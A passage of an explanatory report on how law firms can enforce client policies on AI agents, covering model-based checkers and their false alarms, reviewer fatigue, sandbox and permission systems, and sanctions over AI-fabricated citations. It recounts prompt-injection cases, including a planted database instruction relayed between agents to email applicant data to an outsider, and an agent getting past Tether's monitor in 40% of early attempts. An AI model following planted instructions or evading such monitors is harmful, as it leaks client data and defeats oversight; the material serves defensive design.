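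The extra care took more than 30 seconds per run. Many breaches also remained when ShieldAgent advised an agent during live tasks. On GitLab, a site for programmers, the share of successful tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. The tests used old models, and a newer one would probably do better, but none of the tasks resembled legal work.

A checker also needs the right policy. *RePolicy* (2026) describes a checker that learns to pick the applicable policy from a library before judging the agent's behaviour. At a law firm, software can look up Alder's guidelines by matter number without using a model, though the checker may still have to find the relevant clause in forty pages.

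Ma and Nay make the most modest use of a checker. In their case study, a chat system answers questions about one area of regulation while several supervisory agents watch the conversation. One sends the question and the draft answer to a lawyer if it judges that the question falls outside that area. Others end the conversation if they detect a likely attack or personal data. Ma and Nay report no measured results, and Nay runs Norm Ai, a company in this business. The idea still suits R5 well, because the supervisory agent only has to notice that the press report might matter, and a lawyer decides whether it does.

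### Most alerts will be false

How much work this gives the lawyer depends on how rare breaches are. Suppose the Alder agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are breaches. The checker catches 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm on 5% of everything else. There are 100 breaches, so it catches 90 and misses 10. It also raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900 actions. The share of its alerts that are real is

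90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

These rates are illustrative, though ShieldAgent's false-alarm rate was almost the same. Its 90.1% is a different measure, the share of broken rules that it named.

The following table keeps the checker the same and varies only how often the agent breaks the policy.

| Breaches among 10,000 actions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
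| 4,200 (roughly the share in Wen and colleagues' benchmark) | 3,780 | 420 | 290 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | about 500 | 2% |

A checker that scores well on a benchmark full of breaches can therefore be tiresome in an office where breaches are rare. As the agent improves, a larger share of the alerts will be false, because the checker has fewer real breaches to catch but still raises about as many false alerts. At three minutes per alert, a lawyer would need about 29 hours to review the 585 alerts in the third row.

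Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would make almost half the alerts real, but a checker that flags less usually misses more. At the error rates estimated above for PolicyGuard-4B, about a third of alerts would be real and 20 of the 100 breaches would get through. For R5, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a lawyer's time, while a miss could lead Alder to make its final offer without knowing about the inquiry. The firm should accept quite a lot of false alarms to avoid such a miss, as long as somebody still reads the alerts properly.

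### When the checker shares the agent's mistake

The calculation assumes that the checker misses one breach in ten, whatever caused it. If the agent and the checker run on similar models, the breaches the agent commits may be the ones the checker is worst at spotting. Both models learned from much the same text, perhaps including many news stories in which industry inquiries came to nothing. If that leads the agent to treat the press report as background, the checker may well do the same.

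Suppose half of the 100 breaches are random slips and half come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. If the checker catches 90% of the slips but only 20% of the rest, it stops 55 breaches instead of 90. Testing the checker on randomly chosen breaches wouldn't reveal this, so the firm should test it on mistakes that its own agent has made.

The checker may also repeat the agent's mistakes because of what it is given to read, not just because the models are similar. If it receives only the agent's summary of the press report, it misses anything the summary left out. If it receives the report itself, any planted text that misled the agent may mislead the checker too.

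Using a model from another developer should help, but the errors still won't be independent, because developers train on overlapping material. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT models as judges while training their own models and then, as a precaution, evaluated the results with Claude Opus 4.8, which is from a different family.

Their work also suggests that a check by the same model has some value. When they trained a model using its own earlier version as the judge, the trained model beat plain system prompting in 89.2% of comparisons, against 94.7% with a stronger judge. It may be easier for a model to recognise a bad answer than to avoid giving one. Kariyappa and Suh similarly found that Gemma detected conflicts between instructions that it failed to resolve in its own answers.

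### A lawyer decides

The natural review points that Harvey lists, such as sending communications outside the firm, depend on a lawyer looking at what the agent proposes. Mixus, a company that sells email-based agents to law firms, builds its product around that step. A lawyer emails a task to the agent, copies in colleagues, and gets back a marked-up contract or a list of issues. According to Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026), a talk by Mixus co-founder Elliot Katz, deterministic gates hold the output until a person signs off. Some firms that use Mixus require at least one partner to approve work before it goes to a client.

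An audience member asked how Mixus stops reviewers from approving everything, and whether it could make them show they understood the document. Katz answered that the record names the person who approved the work, so reviewers feel the same pressure as an associate checking a document today. That is a reasonable incentive, but he offered no evidence that it works. In his demonstration, an associate approves a set of financing documents by replying that "everything looks good". As with the citation sign-offs in R4, the gate can't detect whether she opened the documents.

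The best recent evidence on approval by habit comes from programming. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, giving 11,429 reviews over seven months.

| | Reviewers' first tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
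| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The reviewers had not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Yu and colleagues suspect habit because the reviewers who became more willing to approve AI-written code also tended to comment on it less. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and if the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more. Nor were reviewers approving blindly, since even at the end they left more than half of the changes unapproved.

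Other studies of programmers' tools also report fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing what their agents did because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do.

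A lawyer would face the same difficulty with a prompt that reads "Send to Alder Project?", because it doesn't list the six people who would receive the email. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a fuller approval screen that shows the details of the action, the policy, relevant earlier actions, and their combined effect. For the Alder email, the screen would list the six recipients, mark the two outsiders, show the text of R2, and state that the summary draws on the bid documents.

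*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends five hundred, and argues that by the three-hundredth the reviewer will approve almost anything. If so many false alerts lead the lawyer in the earlier calculation to approve half of the real breaches the checker flags, the firm stops 45 breaches out of 100, about as many as it would with a checker half as sensitive and a lawyer who read every alert.

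Lawyers may review more carefully than programmers, since they can lose a client or their licence over a mistake. None of these programming studies tested that. A firm can test it by occasionally slipping a faulty draft into the queue, and it can rotate reviewers and look into long runs of approvals, as Yu and colleagues recommend.

R5 also raises a problem of omission. A lawyer can only approve a proposal she sees, and an agent that overlooks the press report proposes nothing. The firm could require the agent to end each session with a list of new developments, each marked "tell Alder" or "don't tell Alder", for a lawyer to confirm. The lawyer could then catch some omissions, but not those where the agent left the development off the list.

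Approval also takes time. Yu and colleagues found that the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute mainly to queues. A message to Alder that waits 13 hours for approval may no longer be prompt, so a safeguard for R2 could cause a breach of R5.

### Training a model to reason from principles

A firm could use a model that is better at applying principles, instead of adding a check around the agent. Bell and colleagues train models to do this with any set of principles, including ones not used in training. The trained model responds in stages.

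1. It drafts an answer.
2. It considers how well the draft follows the principles in its prompt, and decides whether to keep or revise it.
3. If it decides to revise, it writes a critique and a new answer.

In the first phase of training, the model learns this format from examples written mostly by GPT-4.1. In the second, it practises on prompts with randomly chosen sets of principles and is rewarded when a judge model prefers its revision to its draft. Another part of the reward compares the draft with the untrained model's answer, so the model can't succeed by writing bad drafts and fixing them.

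Bell and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 new principles, such as being friendly and respecting personal boundaries. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, the judge preferred the trained model's answer to one from the original model with the same principles in its system prompt. The trained models also beat untrained ones instructed step by step to criticise and revise their drafts. They won by smaller margins in most tests on medical and financial ethics.

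The researchers also tried lawyers' conduct rules, but only for testing. Their list of 53 includes a duty to "keep clients reasonably informed", which is close to R5. According to the judge, only one of four models clearly beat plain system prompting on the full list, winning 73.9% of comparisons. The other three won between 47% and 49%, which is no better than chance.

Bell and colleagues don't trust these legal results and left them out of their main findings. When they cut the list to 12 principles so that human raters could manage it, one model's score fell from 48.7% to 15.8%. The raters disagreed with the judge. In the legal comparisons where they had a clear majority, they preferred the trained model's answer to the one from system prompting 88% of the time. But the sample was small, and the researchers recruited the raters through an online platform, not a law firm. The 12 principles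 also left out the duties of communication and confidentiality, so the raters never assessed the duty that R5 resembles.

All the tests used written answers to questions, so they don't show whether an agent would notice a press report in the middle of another job and write to the client. A win means only that one answer followed the principles better than another, and the better answer may still break one of them.

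The method has practical limits too. It gives a firm no way to rank principles, so the model has to balance R5 and R2 itself when they conflict. Training a model also requires access to its parameters, which firms don't have with most commercial products. The written critique could help a lawyer see how the model weighed the duty to inform Alder, but Bell and colleagues can't rule out that the real basis for the answer differs from the critique.

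### Should a model enforce anything?

Sceptics object that using a model to enforce rules brings back the unreliability that enforcement was meant to remove. The checker is another model with an instruction, so in Baracaldo's terms it is still soft enforcement. According to *ConsisGuard* (2026), a checker that explains its reasoning can still misapply the policy in that reasoning, or reason correctly and then return a verdict that doesn't follow.

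A checker may also make people careless. A partner who knows that the system checks for material developments may read the file less closely, which could leave the firm worse off than if it had no checker.

Supporters answer that code alone leaves the most important professional duties unchecked. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* estimates that rules in code would leave about a quarter of requirements uncovered. In a law firm, those include telling clients what they need to know and taking reasonable care of their secrets. Nobody has a deterministic check for these duties, so a firm that rejects an unreliable checker will usually have no check on them at all.

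Wen and colleagues add that hard-coded rules are poor at catching breaches that build up over many steps, such as when a shopping agent exceeds a 200-dollar budget one item at a time. This is a weak example, because a gate can easily keep a running total, as it would for the research hours in R3. Their case is stronger when there is no total to track, as with five routine emails to a supplier that might together reveal that Alder is about to bid.

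Much of the disagreement depends on what the model can do. If it can only hold actions that the code would have allowed, a missed breach leaves the firm no worse off than having no checker, apart from false alarms and misplaced confidence in the checker. If it can release actions that the code would have blocked, each of its mistakes may become a breach. So a firm can reasonably let a model add restrictions but not remove them. The sceptics are right about the address half of R2, where the firm has no reason to use a model. The supporters have the better case on R5, provided nobody describes the checker as a guarantee.

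### Sorting actions by harm

A firm can't have a lawyer approve 10,000 actions, and most don't need approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first blocks what is always forbidden, then allows what is clearly low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. The paper classifies actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. For the Alder agent, the result might look like this.

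| Action | If it goes wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a Birch file | Serious, and nobody can undo it | Code blocks it, and no approval from the Alder team can release it |
| Saving a new draft in Alder's folder | Minor, and easy to undo | Code allows it and logs it |
| Replacing the team's working draft | Could be serious, but the old version survives | A model-based checker looks for problems, and the system keeps every version |
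| Emailing the deal team about a meeting | Usually minor, but nobody can recall it | Code checks the addresses, and a checker holds the email if it seems to contain more |
| Filing the submission | Serious, and hard to undo | Code checks the citation sign-offs, then a lawyer approves |

Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 actions are harmless ones like saving drafts, 1,900 go to the checker and the 100 most serious go straight to a lawyer. With the same error rates as before, the checker raises about 111 alerts, of which 17 are real. The lawyer now has 211 items to review instead of 585, including all 100 of the most serious actions. Breaches among the 8,000 pass without review, so the firm must be right that they do little harm and should check a random sample now and then.

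The firm can also change which row an action belongs to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends letting people undo an agent's actions, so that they don't have to catch every problem in advance. For example, a firm could delay outgoing emails by ten minutes so that a lawyer who spots a mistake can cancel the message. A refusal should also cover more than one tool call. If a lawyer stops the agent from emailing the bid summary, the gate should stop it from sharing the same document by another route.

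R5 doesn't fit the table well because the harm comes from staying silent, and it gets harder to repair every hour. When the checker flags the press report, the software could send it to the associate at once and pass it to the partner if nobody has decided within an hour. Reports the checker marks as immaterial could go into a short daily list of headlines. An associate can read the list in two minutes and may recognise a report that matters to Alder.

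## How do enforced policies fail?

A rule that needs no judgement can still fail after the firm has translated it correctly. Even if the R2 gate contains exactly what Alder agreed, the bid summary can reach an outsider if the agent uses a route without a gate or the approved list is a week out of date.

### The action takes a route without a gate

Suppose the Alder agent can run small programs, which saves the team hours of converting and numbering documents. One program, written by a paralegal, assembles a bundle and uploads it to a site that the seller's lawyers can open. When the agent makes a tool call to run it, the gate on the email tool never receives the call, and a gate on the "run program" tool would have only the program's harmless name to check.

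A firm can put the check in the operating system, which any program has to go through to open a file or contact another computer, whichever tool call started the program. *ActPlane* enforces rules this way. It labels a program that reads a restricted file, passes the label to whatever that program writes or starts, and can stop any program with the label from connecting to an outside address.

Its developers took 38 rules from the instruction files of software projects and produced five recorded runs for each. Two runs complied with the rule, and the other three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, and a file that looked harmless, respectively. An agent then continued each run under different kinds of enforcement. A breach counted as resolved only if the agent went on to comply.

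| Enforcement | Breaches resolved (of 114) | Compliant runs handled correctly (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Code matches patterns in tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| Code tracks labels between tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane, refusing without a reason | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane, refusing with a reason | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

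The methods did about equally well on direct breaches, but the three that examine tool calls scored close to zero on hidden ones. Two versions of ActPlane, one that explained the rule when it refused an action and one that didn't, each detected about three quarters of the breaches. Agents complied after 98% of detections with the explanation and 31% without it.

The developers built this test around the routes their own system covers, and a language model judged the outcomes. ActPlane's lead would be smaller in an office where agents rarely run programs.

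A check in the operating system can also miss unsafe actions. In 361 workplace tasks designed to tempt an agent into unsafe actions, an unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these and missed 28. In some of the missed cases, the harm was in a message or the contents of a file. In others, the agent changed something inside a separate service, such as a database or a file server. These cases matter to law firms because their document and email systems are usually separate services. A check on the agent's own computer may be unable to distinguish sharing a Birch file inside the document system from any other connection to that system.

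*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious design from Google and Google DeepMind. Tether runs each command on a disposable copy of the files and holds back its network requests. It uses the command's requests to the operating system to work out what the command did, then compares that with the policy. If the policy allows everything, Tether keeps the changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both. With the paralegal's program, the bundle would exist only in the disposable copy when Tether refused the upload.

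Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. A model-based checker from Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. The checker missed attacks inside scripts because the command line didn't show what the script would do.

The perfect score applies only to runs "within its scope". The researchers excluded runs that query databases or leave programs running in the background, although a strict policy can block both outright. They also estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a person or a model to read the content. They refined their policy on the benchmarks' own recorded runs, so a firm should expect more than 4.7% false alarms on new work.

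Adding a second agent can create another way for enforced policies to fail. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, protects a single agent by dividing its work between two models. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model plans the job from the user's request alone, while the other reads emails and documents but has no tools. Text planted in a document can affect what the model that reads it writes, but it can't add a step to the plan.

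*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this protection can fail when one agent instructs another. In the test, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, a coordinating agent summarised them, and a third agent emailed the summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider. Each agent ran CaMeL, and the first two kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so it also emailed the details to the outsider.

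The Alder team could have the same problem if one agent reads the seller's data room and another writes letters. Peters-Gill and colleagues solve it by passing document content through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model never reads. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channel.

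These tests ran without any policies on the tools. A gate that compared recipients with R2's approved list would have blocked the outsider's address, whichever agent proposed it. So the firm should put each gate on the tool itself and limit the agent's computer to network connections with gated tools. For actions inside the document system, the firm also needs that system's own permissions.

### The facts are wrong

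R1's gate checks which matter a document is filed under. If a secretary saves Birch's board paper under Matter 101 by mistake, the gate will give it to the Alder agent, and the log will record a permitted action.

Sistla and colleagues' main example depends on its records in the same way. A company's inventory file starts with the label "sensitive", and every other file starts as "public". When the agent copies the inventory into a report, the report is labeled "sensitive" too, and Tether blocks the upload. But if an employee had already saved a copy of the inventory under another name, that copy would start as "public" and Tether would allow its upload. The score of 344 out of 344 doesn't measure whether the starting labels are correct.

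Most rules depend on outside facts like these. *ActPlane* examined 1,127 policies that software could in principle check, and only 26.4% named every file, command or pattern needed for the check. The rest depended on facts about the project or the current task. That share may be even lower for a law firm's policies, since R2 doesn't work without a list of names.

Agents make filing errors more harmful. Suppose Birch's matter has 4,000 documents and staff misfile one in 400, which would be a good record. Ten Birch documents are then outside the wall. A lawyer on the Alder team might never come across them, but an agent that searches all of Matter 101 for "bid" will probably return them near the top of its results.

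An enforced policy can also take effect too late. Suppose the firm discovers that a lawyer on the Alder team once advised Birch, and removes her access at noon. Her agent had opened Alder's valuation that morning. The gate blocks any new document, but the valuation is still in the agent's context window and perhaps in its notes. To make the change effective, the software has to end her open sessions and lock the notes and drafts that came from them.

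Messages can also reach the wrong person even when the list of recipients is accurate. The finance director's address is on R2's list, but her mailbox forwards everything to an assistant who isn't on the deal team. The gate compares addresses, so it can't detect the forwarding. The firm has to ask Alder who reads each mailbox.

For R1, the firm can treat documents without a label as restricted, though this will block some documents unnecessarily. It can also compare two facts that should agree, for instance by searching Matter 101 every night for documents that mention Birch. Some results will be false alarms, because Alder's lawyers write about their rival, but a paralegal can sort a short list in a few minutes. For R2, the firm can give each entry on the approved list an owner and an expiry date, so that somebody at Alder confirms it every month.

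### Permitted actions add up to a forbidden result

Suppose Alder agrees to an exception to R2. The agent may answer routine questions about financing from the seller's advisers, using a list of 20 approved facts. On Monday one adviser asks what share of the price Alder would borrow, and the agent answers 60%. On Thursday another asks how large the loan would be, and the agent answers 270 million. Neither answer contains the bid, but anyone who has both can calculate it:

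270 million / 0.6 = 450 million

A gate that checks each answer separately allows both. A gate that stores past answers could refuse the second, but only if someone had listed that pair as dangerous and entered the fact that the two advisers work for the same side. Twenty facts make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so nobody will list them all.

Labels that follow information from file to file don't help much here, because Alder wants to release some figures from its bid documents. The gate blocks every answer if both figures carry the label "bid", which makes the exception useless, and it lets the price out if neither figure does.

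Instead of checking 190 pairs, a lawyer can check all 20 facts together. If she can't work out the bid from them and what the seller already knows, no smaller selection will reveal it either. She can do this once before the agent answers anything, and again whenever a fact changes. If the full list does reveal the bid, she removes facts until it doesn't. She may still miss a clever inference.

An outsider can also influence which permitted action the agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that even under their stricter version of CaMeL, outside text can steer the agent between branches already in its plan. If the plan includes "when the seller asks for proof of funds, send the bank's letter", the seller can get the letter by asking, though Alder may have wanted to hold it back until the final round. The remedy is to add that condition to the rule, so that the gate holds the letter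 until the partner has opened the final round.

### The rule blocks legitimate work

On the night the bid is due, Alder's general counsel falls ill and names a deputy over the phone. The deputy isn't on the approved list, so the gate blocks the agent's email. The partner is on a plane, so the associate copies the summary into an email from her own account and sends it. The gate has worked as designed, but the summary has gone out without any check on the address or the attachment, and the associate has learned that bypassing the gate is quicker.

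Nobody needs bad intentions for this to happen, as the users who tired of approval prompts showed.

Researchers have measured how much work enforcement prevents, most often for CaMeL and Progent. Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, starts with the user's request. A language model writes a list of the tool calls that the job needs, and the gate blocks everything else. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the list. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically if

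*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so the agent can lose permissions without anyone's approval but can't gain any. A logic solver makes the comparison. For the Alder email, the model could narrow the permitted recipients to the deal team once the agent has opened the team list. Adding the deputy would need approval.

In their own tests on AgentDojo, with an agent running on GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and report that the agent remained about as useful. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, but the software approved all of those automatically in the main test, so the result doesn't include the delay a real approver would cause.

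Early assessments of CaMeL were also favourable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo at "comparable task performance". Tests from 2026 found a much larger drop in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (June 2026), the agent completed 59 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with Progent and 29 of the same tasks with CaMeL. In *Kairos* (October 2026), an agent running on GPT-4.1 completed 82.7% of harmless tasks without a defence and fewer than half with CaMeL.

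Both of those papers promote a rival system. The results from Peters-Gill and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because one of them, Shumailov, helped design CaMeL. They tested agents built on five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, and adding CaMeL lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. No security policies were switched on in the tests, so these losses come from CaMeL's design alone.

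The size of the loss depends on the set-up. CaMeL's planning model writes its program before any tool returns a result, so it needs a description of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results. CaMeL's losses also come with a security benefit. In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, it was the only system that stopped all 629 attacks, while Progent let through 24.

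The loss is probably largest on work where the next step depends on something the agent has yet to read. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several other defences on tasks that change along the way, and all those built on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. "Deal with whatever the authority's letter asks for" is a normal request in a law firm, and a plan fixed in advance is poorly suited to it.

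Some refusals are also defensible. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files, and seven involved contact with outside computers that the job description didn't mention. Sistla and colleagues suggest Tether could ask the user in such cases instead of refusing.

The firm needs a way to approve an exception for the general counsel's deputy at 11 p.m. It can name a second partner who may approve a recipient for that document and that night only. It can also count how often people do by hand what the gate has just blocked. If associates resend half of the blocked emails themselves, either the rule is wrong or they are ignoring it, and the firm needs to find out which.

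### Two binding rules conflict

Suppose a case has ended and the protective order requires the firm to destroy the other side's documents within 60 days, but firm policy requires it to keep every file for seven years. The gate enforces both rules. When the agent that cleans up closed matters proposes to delete the documents, whether the gate allows the deletion depends on how the software resolves conflicts between rules.

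| Method | What happens to the deletion | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Any refusal wins, as in Tether | The retention rule blocks it | The firm breaches the order on day 61 |
| The highest-ranked policy decides, as in Progent | It goes ahead, if the order ranks first and the code expressly permits it | The firm can comply with the order |
| Lower layers can only add restrictions, as in ActPlane | A firm-wide retention rule blocks it, whatever the matter team adds later | The firm breaches the order on day 61 |

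"Deny wins" is a good default against attackers and mistakes, because adding a permission can't override a prohibition. But it picks the most restrictive rule, which may not be the one with the most authority. A court order outranks firm policy, so the firm has to record each rule's legal rank and use software that applies it. ActPlane instead ranks rules by who loaded them and when, so the firm would have to write an exception for court orders into the retention rule from the start.

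Rank alone doesn't get the documents destroyed either, because it only permits the deletion. If the agent never proposes one, the documents still exist on day 61. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether can't enforce a duty to act, for the reason Schneider gave.

Refusing to act doesn't help when two duties to act conflict. Suppose a court order requires the firm to return the other side's documents, while the client's guidelines require it to hand over the complete file, including those documents, when the case ends. If the enforcement software refuses both actions, the firm breaches both duties. Somebody has to choose which duty to follow. Here the order prevails, so the firm returns the documents to the other side and gives the client the rest of the file with an explanation. The software can help by assigning the task to a named lawyer with a deadline.

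Two conflicting rules may also have the same rank. One court may order the firm to destroy documents that another orders it to preserve for a related case. Neither the software nor the firm can decide which court to disobey. The gate should hold the deletion, because it is irreversible, and alert a lawyer early enough to ask the courts to resolve the conflict before the first deadline.

Conflicts between rules are easiest to find when a new rule arrives. Software can search for existing rules that cover the same documents and forbid what the new one requires. A lawyer then has 60 days to resolve the conflict.

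### The software is faulty, or someone changes it

An organisation can set a data loss prevention policy that keeps Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, from processing emails and documents with a confidential label. In early 2026, a fault led Copilot's chat to summarise some of these emails anyway. In a notice to administrators, quoted by Willing in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, Microsoft admitted that the chat had "incorrectly processed" labelled messages.

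Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) cites Microsoft's notice of 3 February, which said a "code issue" let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers, whose policies were correct throughout, had first reported the problem on 21 January, and a fix was on its way to them by 10 February.

Microsoft told Windows Report, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is a fair answer when the policy is an ethical wall, since the lawyer had written the emails herself, but not when a client has banned AI. If Elm's lawyers relied on the confidential label to enforce its ban, Copilot could have processed the advice they had sent to Elm, even if no other person read it.

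A firm can't inspect Microsoft's code, but it can plant an invented phrase in a labelled item and ask Copilot about it, as it would to test an ethical wall. Office 365 IT Pros did this after the fix had arrived, using a labelled email about "Project Bunny". Copilot reported that a reference existed but withheld the content. A firm could run this test every week and after every update, with a labelled item in each folder, because testing only the inbox would have missed this fault.

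Formal proofs don't remove the need for such tests. Sistla and colleagues used software to prove several properties of their policy, such as that secret data is never sent to an outside computer. The proofs apply only if Tether correctly identifies what each command did. When the researchers told an agent to get past the system, the agent at first succeeded in 40% of attempts, because the part that watches commands had gaps. After they fixed these, the rate fell to zero in the third version. That test covered only ten tasks, so other gaps may remain.

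Someone may also change a working rule without the authority to do so. On the night before the bid, an associate asks the help desk to add an address to R2's approved list. A technician has the access to edit the list and adds the address, though only the partner in charge has the authority to change it. The gate then sends the summary to the new address because it is on the list.

An agent's own software can also change a policy improperly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in a tool's output could lead the model that updates Progent's policy to relax it. The solver will flag the new permission, but that protects the firm only if a person reviews the request. ActPlane prevents the agent from altering any rules loaded before the agent started, though the technician could still change them before the next session.

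To prevent that, the firm can require the partner to confirm each change from her own account before it takes effect. As a backstop, software outside the help desk's control can check every hour that the rules and lists in force match the last approved version. If they don't, it can restore that version and alert the partner, so the agent can keep working under the terms that Alder accepted.

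## How can a firm show that its agent followed the policy?

Alder's general counsel may ask the firm to show that its agent kept to the agreed terms, and a judge may ask the same after something goes wrong. A copy of the policy doesn't prove that the agent followed it. Since 2025, lawyers at three large US firms with written rules on AI have submitted false citations to a court. Each time, opposing lawyers noticed the errors before the firm did.

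### Three firms that had a policy

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, lawyers from Morgan & Morgan asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming in January 2025 to keep certain evidence out of a trial. Their motion cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. According to the court's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), the lawyer who drafted the motion had uploaded it to the firm's own AI tool with requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine", then filed the result without looking up the cases. His supervisor told the court in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025) that the firm had trained its lawyers when it introduced the tool two months earlier. The drafter still believed the tool could research and write briefs by itself.

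From June 2023, Butler Snow required its lawyers to get written permission from their practice group leader before using a language model for research, and to check every result by traditional methods. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's decision in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a partner broke this policy in May 2025 when he asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them to two motions without checking them. Five citations were false. The lawyer who had drafted the motions checked the partner's additions only for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both. Nobody had ever asked the practice group leader for permission to use ChatGPT. His name was also on both motions, but he approved one within about fifteen minutes and never reviewed the other.

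At Sullivan & Cromwell, lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks who has finished. In the training, they are told to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm nevertheless filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors on 9 April 2026. Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports that these included a case that did not exist.

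Sullivan & Cromwell admitted in a letter in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) that its lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policy and that its separate review of citations had missed the errors. The firm corrected 21 paragraphs of the motion, though it attributed some of the mistakes to human error. The letter is the firm's own account, not a court's finding, and it doesn't identify the AI tool or who used it.

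Mukunda (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* that a database of similar incidents grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many came from small firms and people without a lawyer. Some of the growth may come from courts and opponents looking harder for such errors.

### How the courts treated the lawyers and the firms

| | Lawyer who added the citations | Others whose names were on the document | The firm |
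|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | Removed from the case and fined $3,000 | The supervisor and the local lawyer each paid $1,000, though neither had received the motion before filing | No sanction |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Publicly reprimanded, disqualified from the case and referred to the bar | The lawyer who filed the motions and the practice group leader received the same penalties. The judge released two lawyers who had played no part | Released without sanction |

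The Wyoming judge applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. They can't delegate that responsibility. But courts don't always punish every lawyer who signs. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found three lawyers in breach of conduct rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway.

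Rule 11 doesn't cover the kind of motion in *Johnson v. Dunn*, so the Alabama judge relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which required her to find conduct equivalent to bad faith. She made that finding against the partner partly because he had ignored the firm's repeated warnings. Those warnings also helped the firm, which she found had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct".

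The firm had also paid for an expensive investigation. Twenty-eight lawyers from another firm, Morgan Lewis, checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no more invented ones. The judge cited this work and Butler Snow's own review as a reason not to suspend the three lawyers from practice in her district. She criticised the practice group leader for claiming that his partner had never before added an unchecked citation, though he had described no procedure that would have let him know this.

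A firm that relies on its policy also has to produce it. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, reports that one firm told a court it barred staff from drafting legal documents with AI and trained them on the ban every year. The firm didn't attach the policy, and one judge noted that it never explained how it communicated the policy to its lawyers. The court struck out the whole brief and referred the matter to disciplinary counsel, but didn't decide whether anyone had broken an ethical rule.

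### What carries over to agents

In these cases, AI tools produced the false text, but lawyers broke the rules by choosing to use it and putting their names to it. The cases therefore provide no evidence about how often agents break rules or gates fail.

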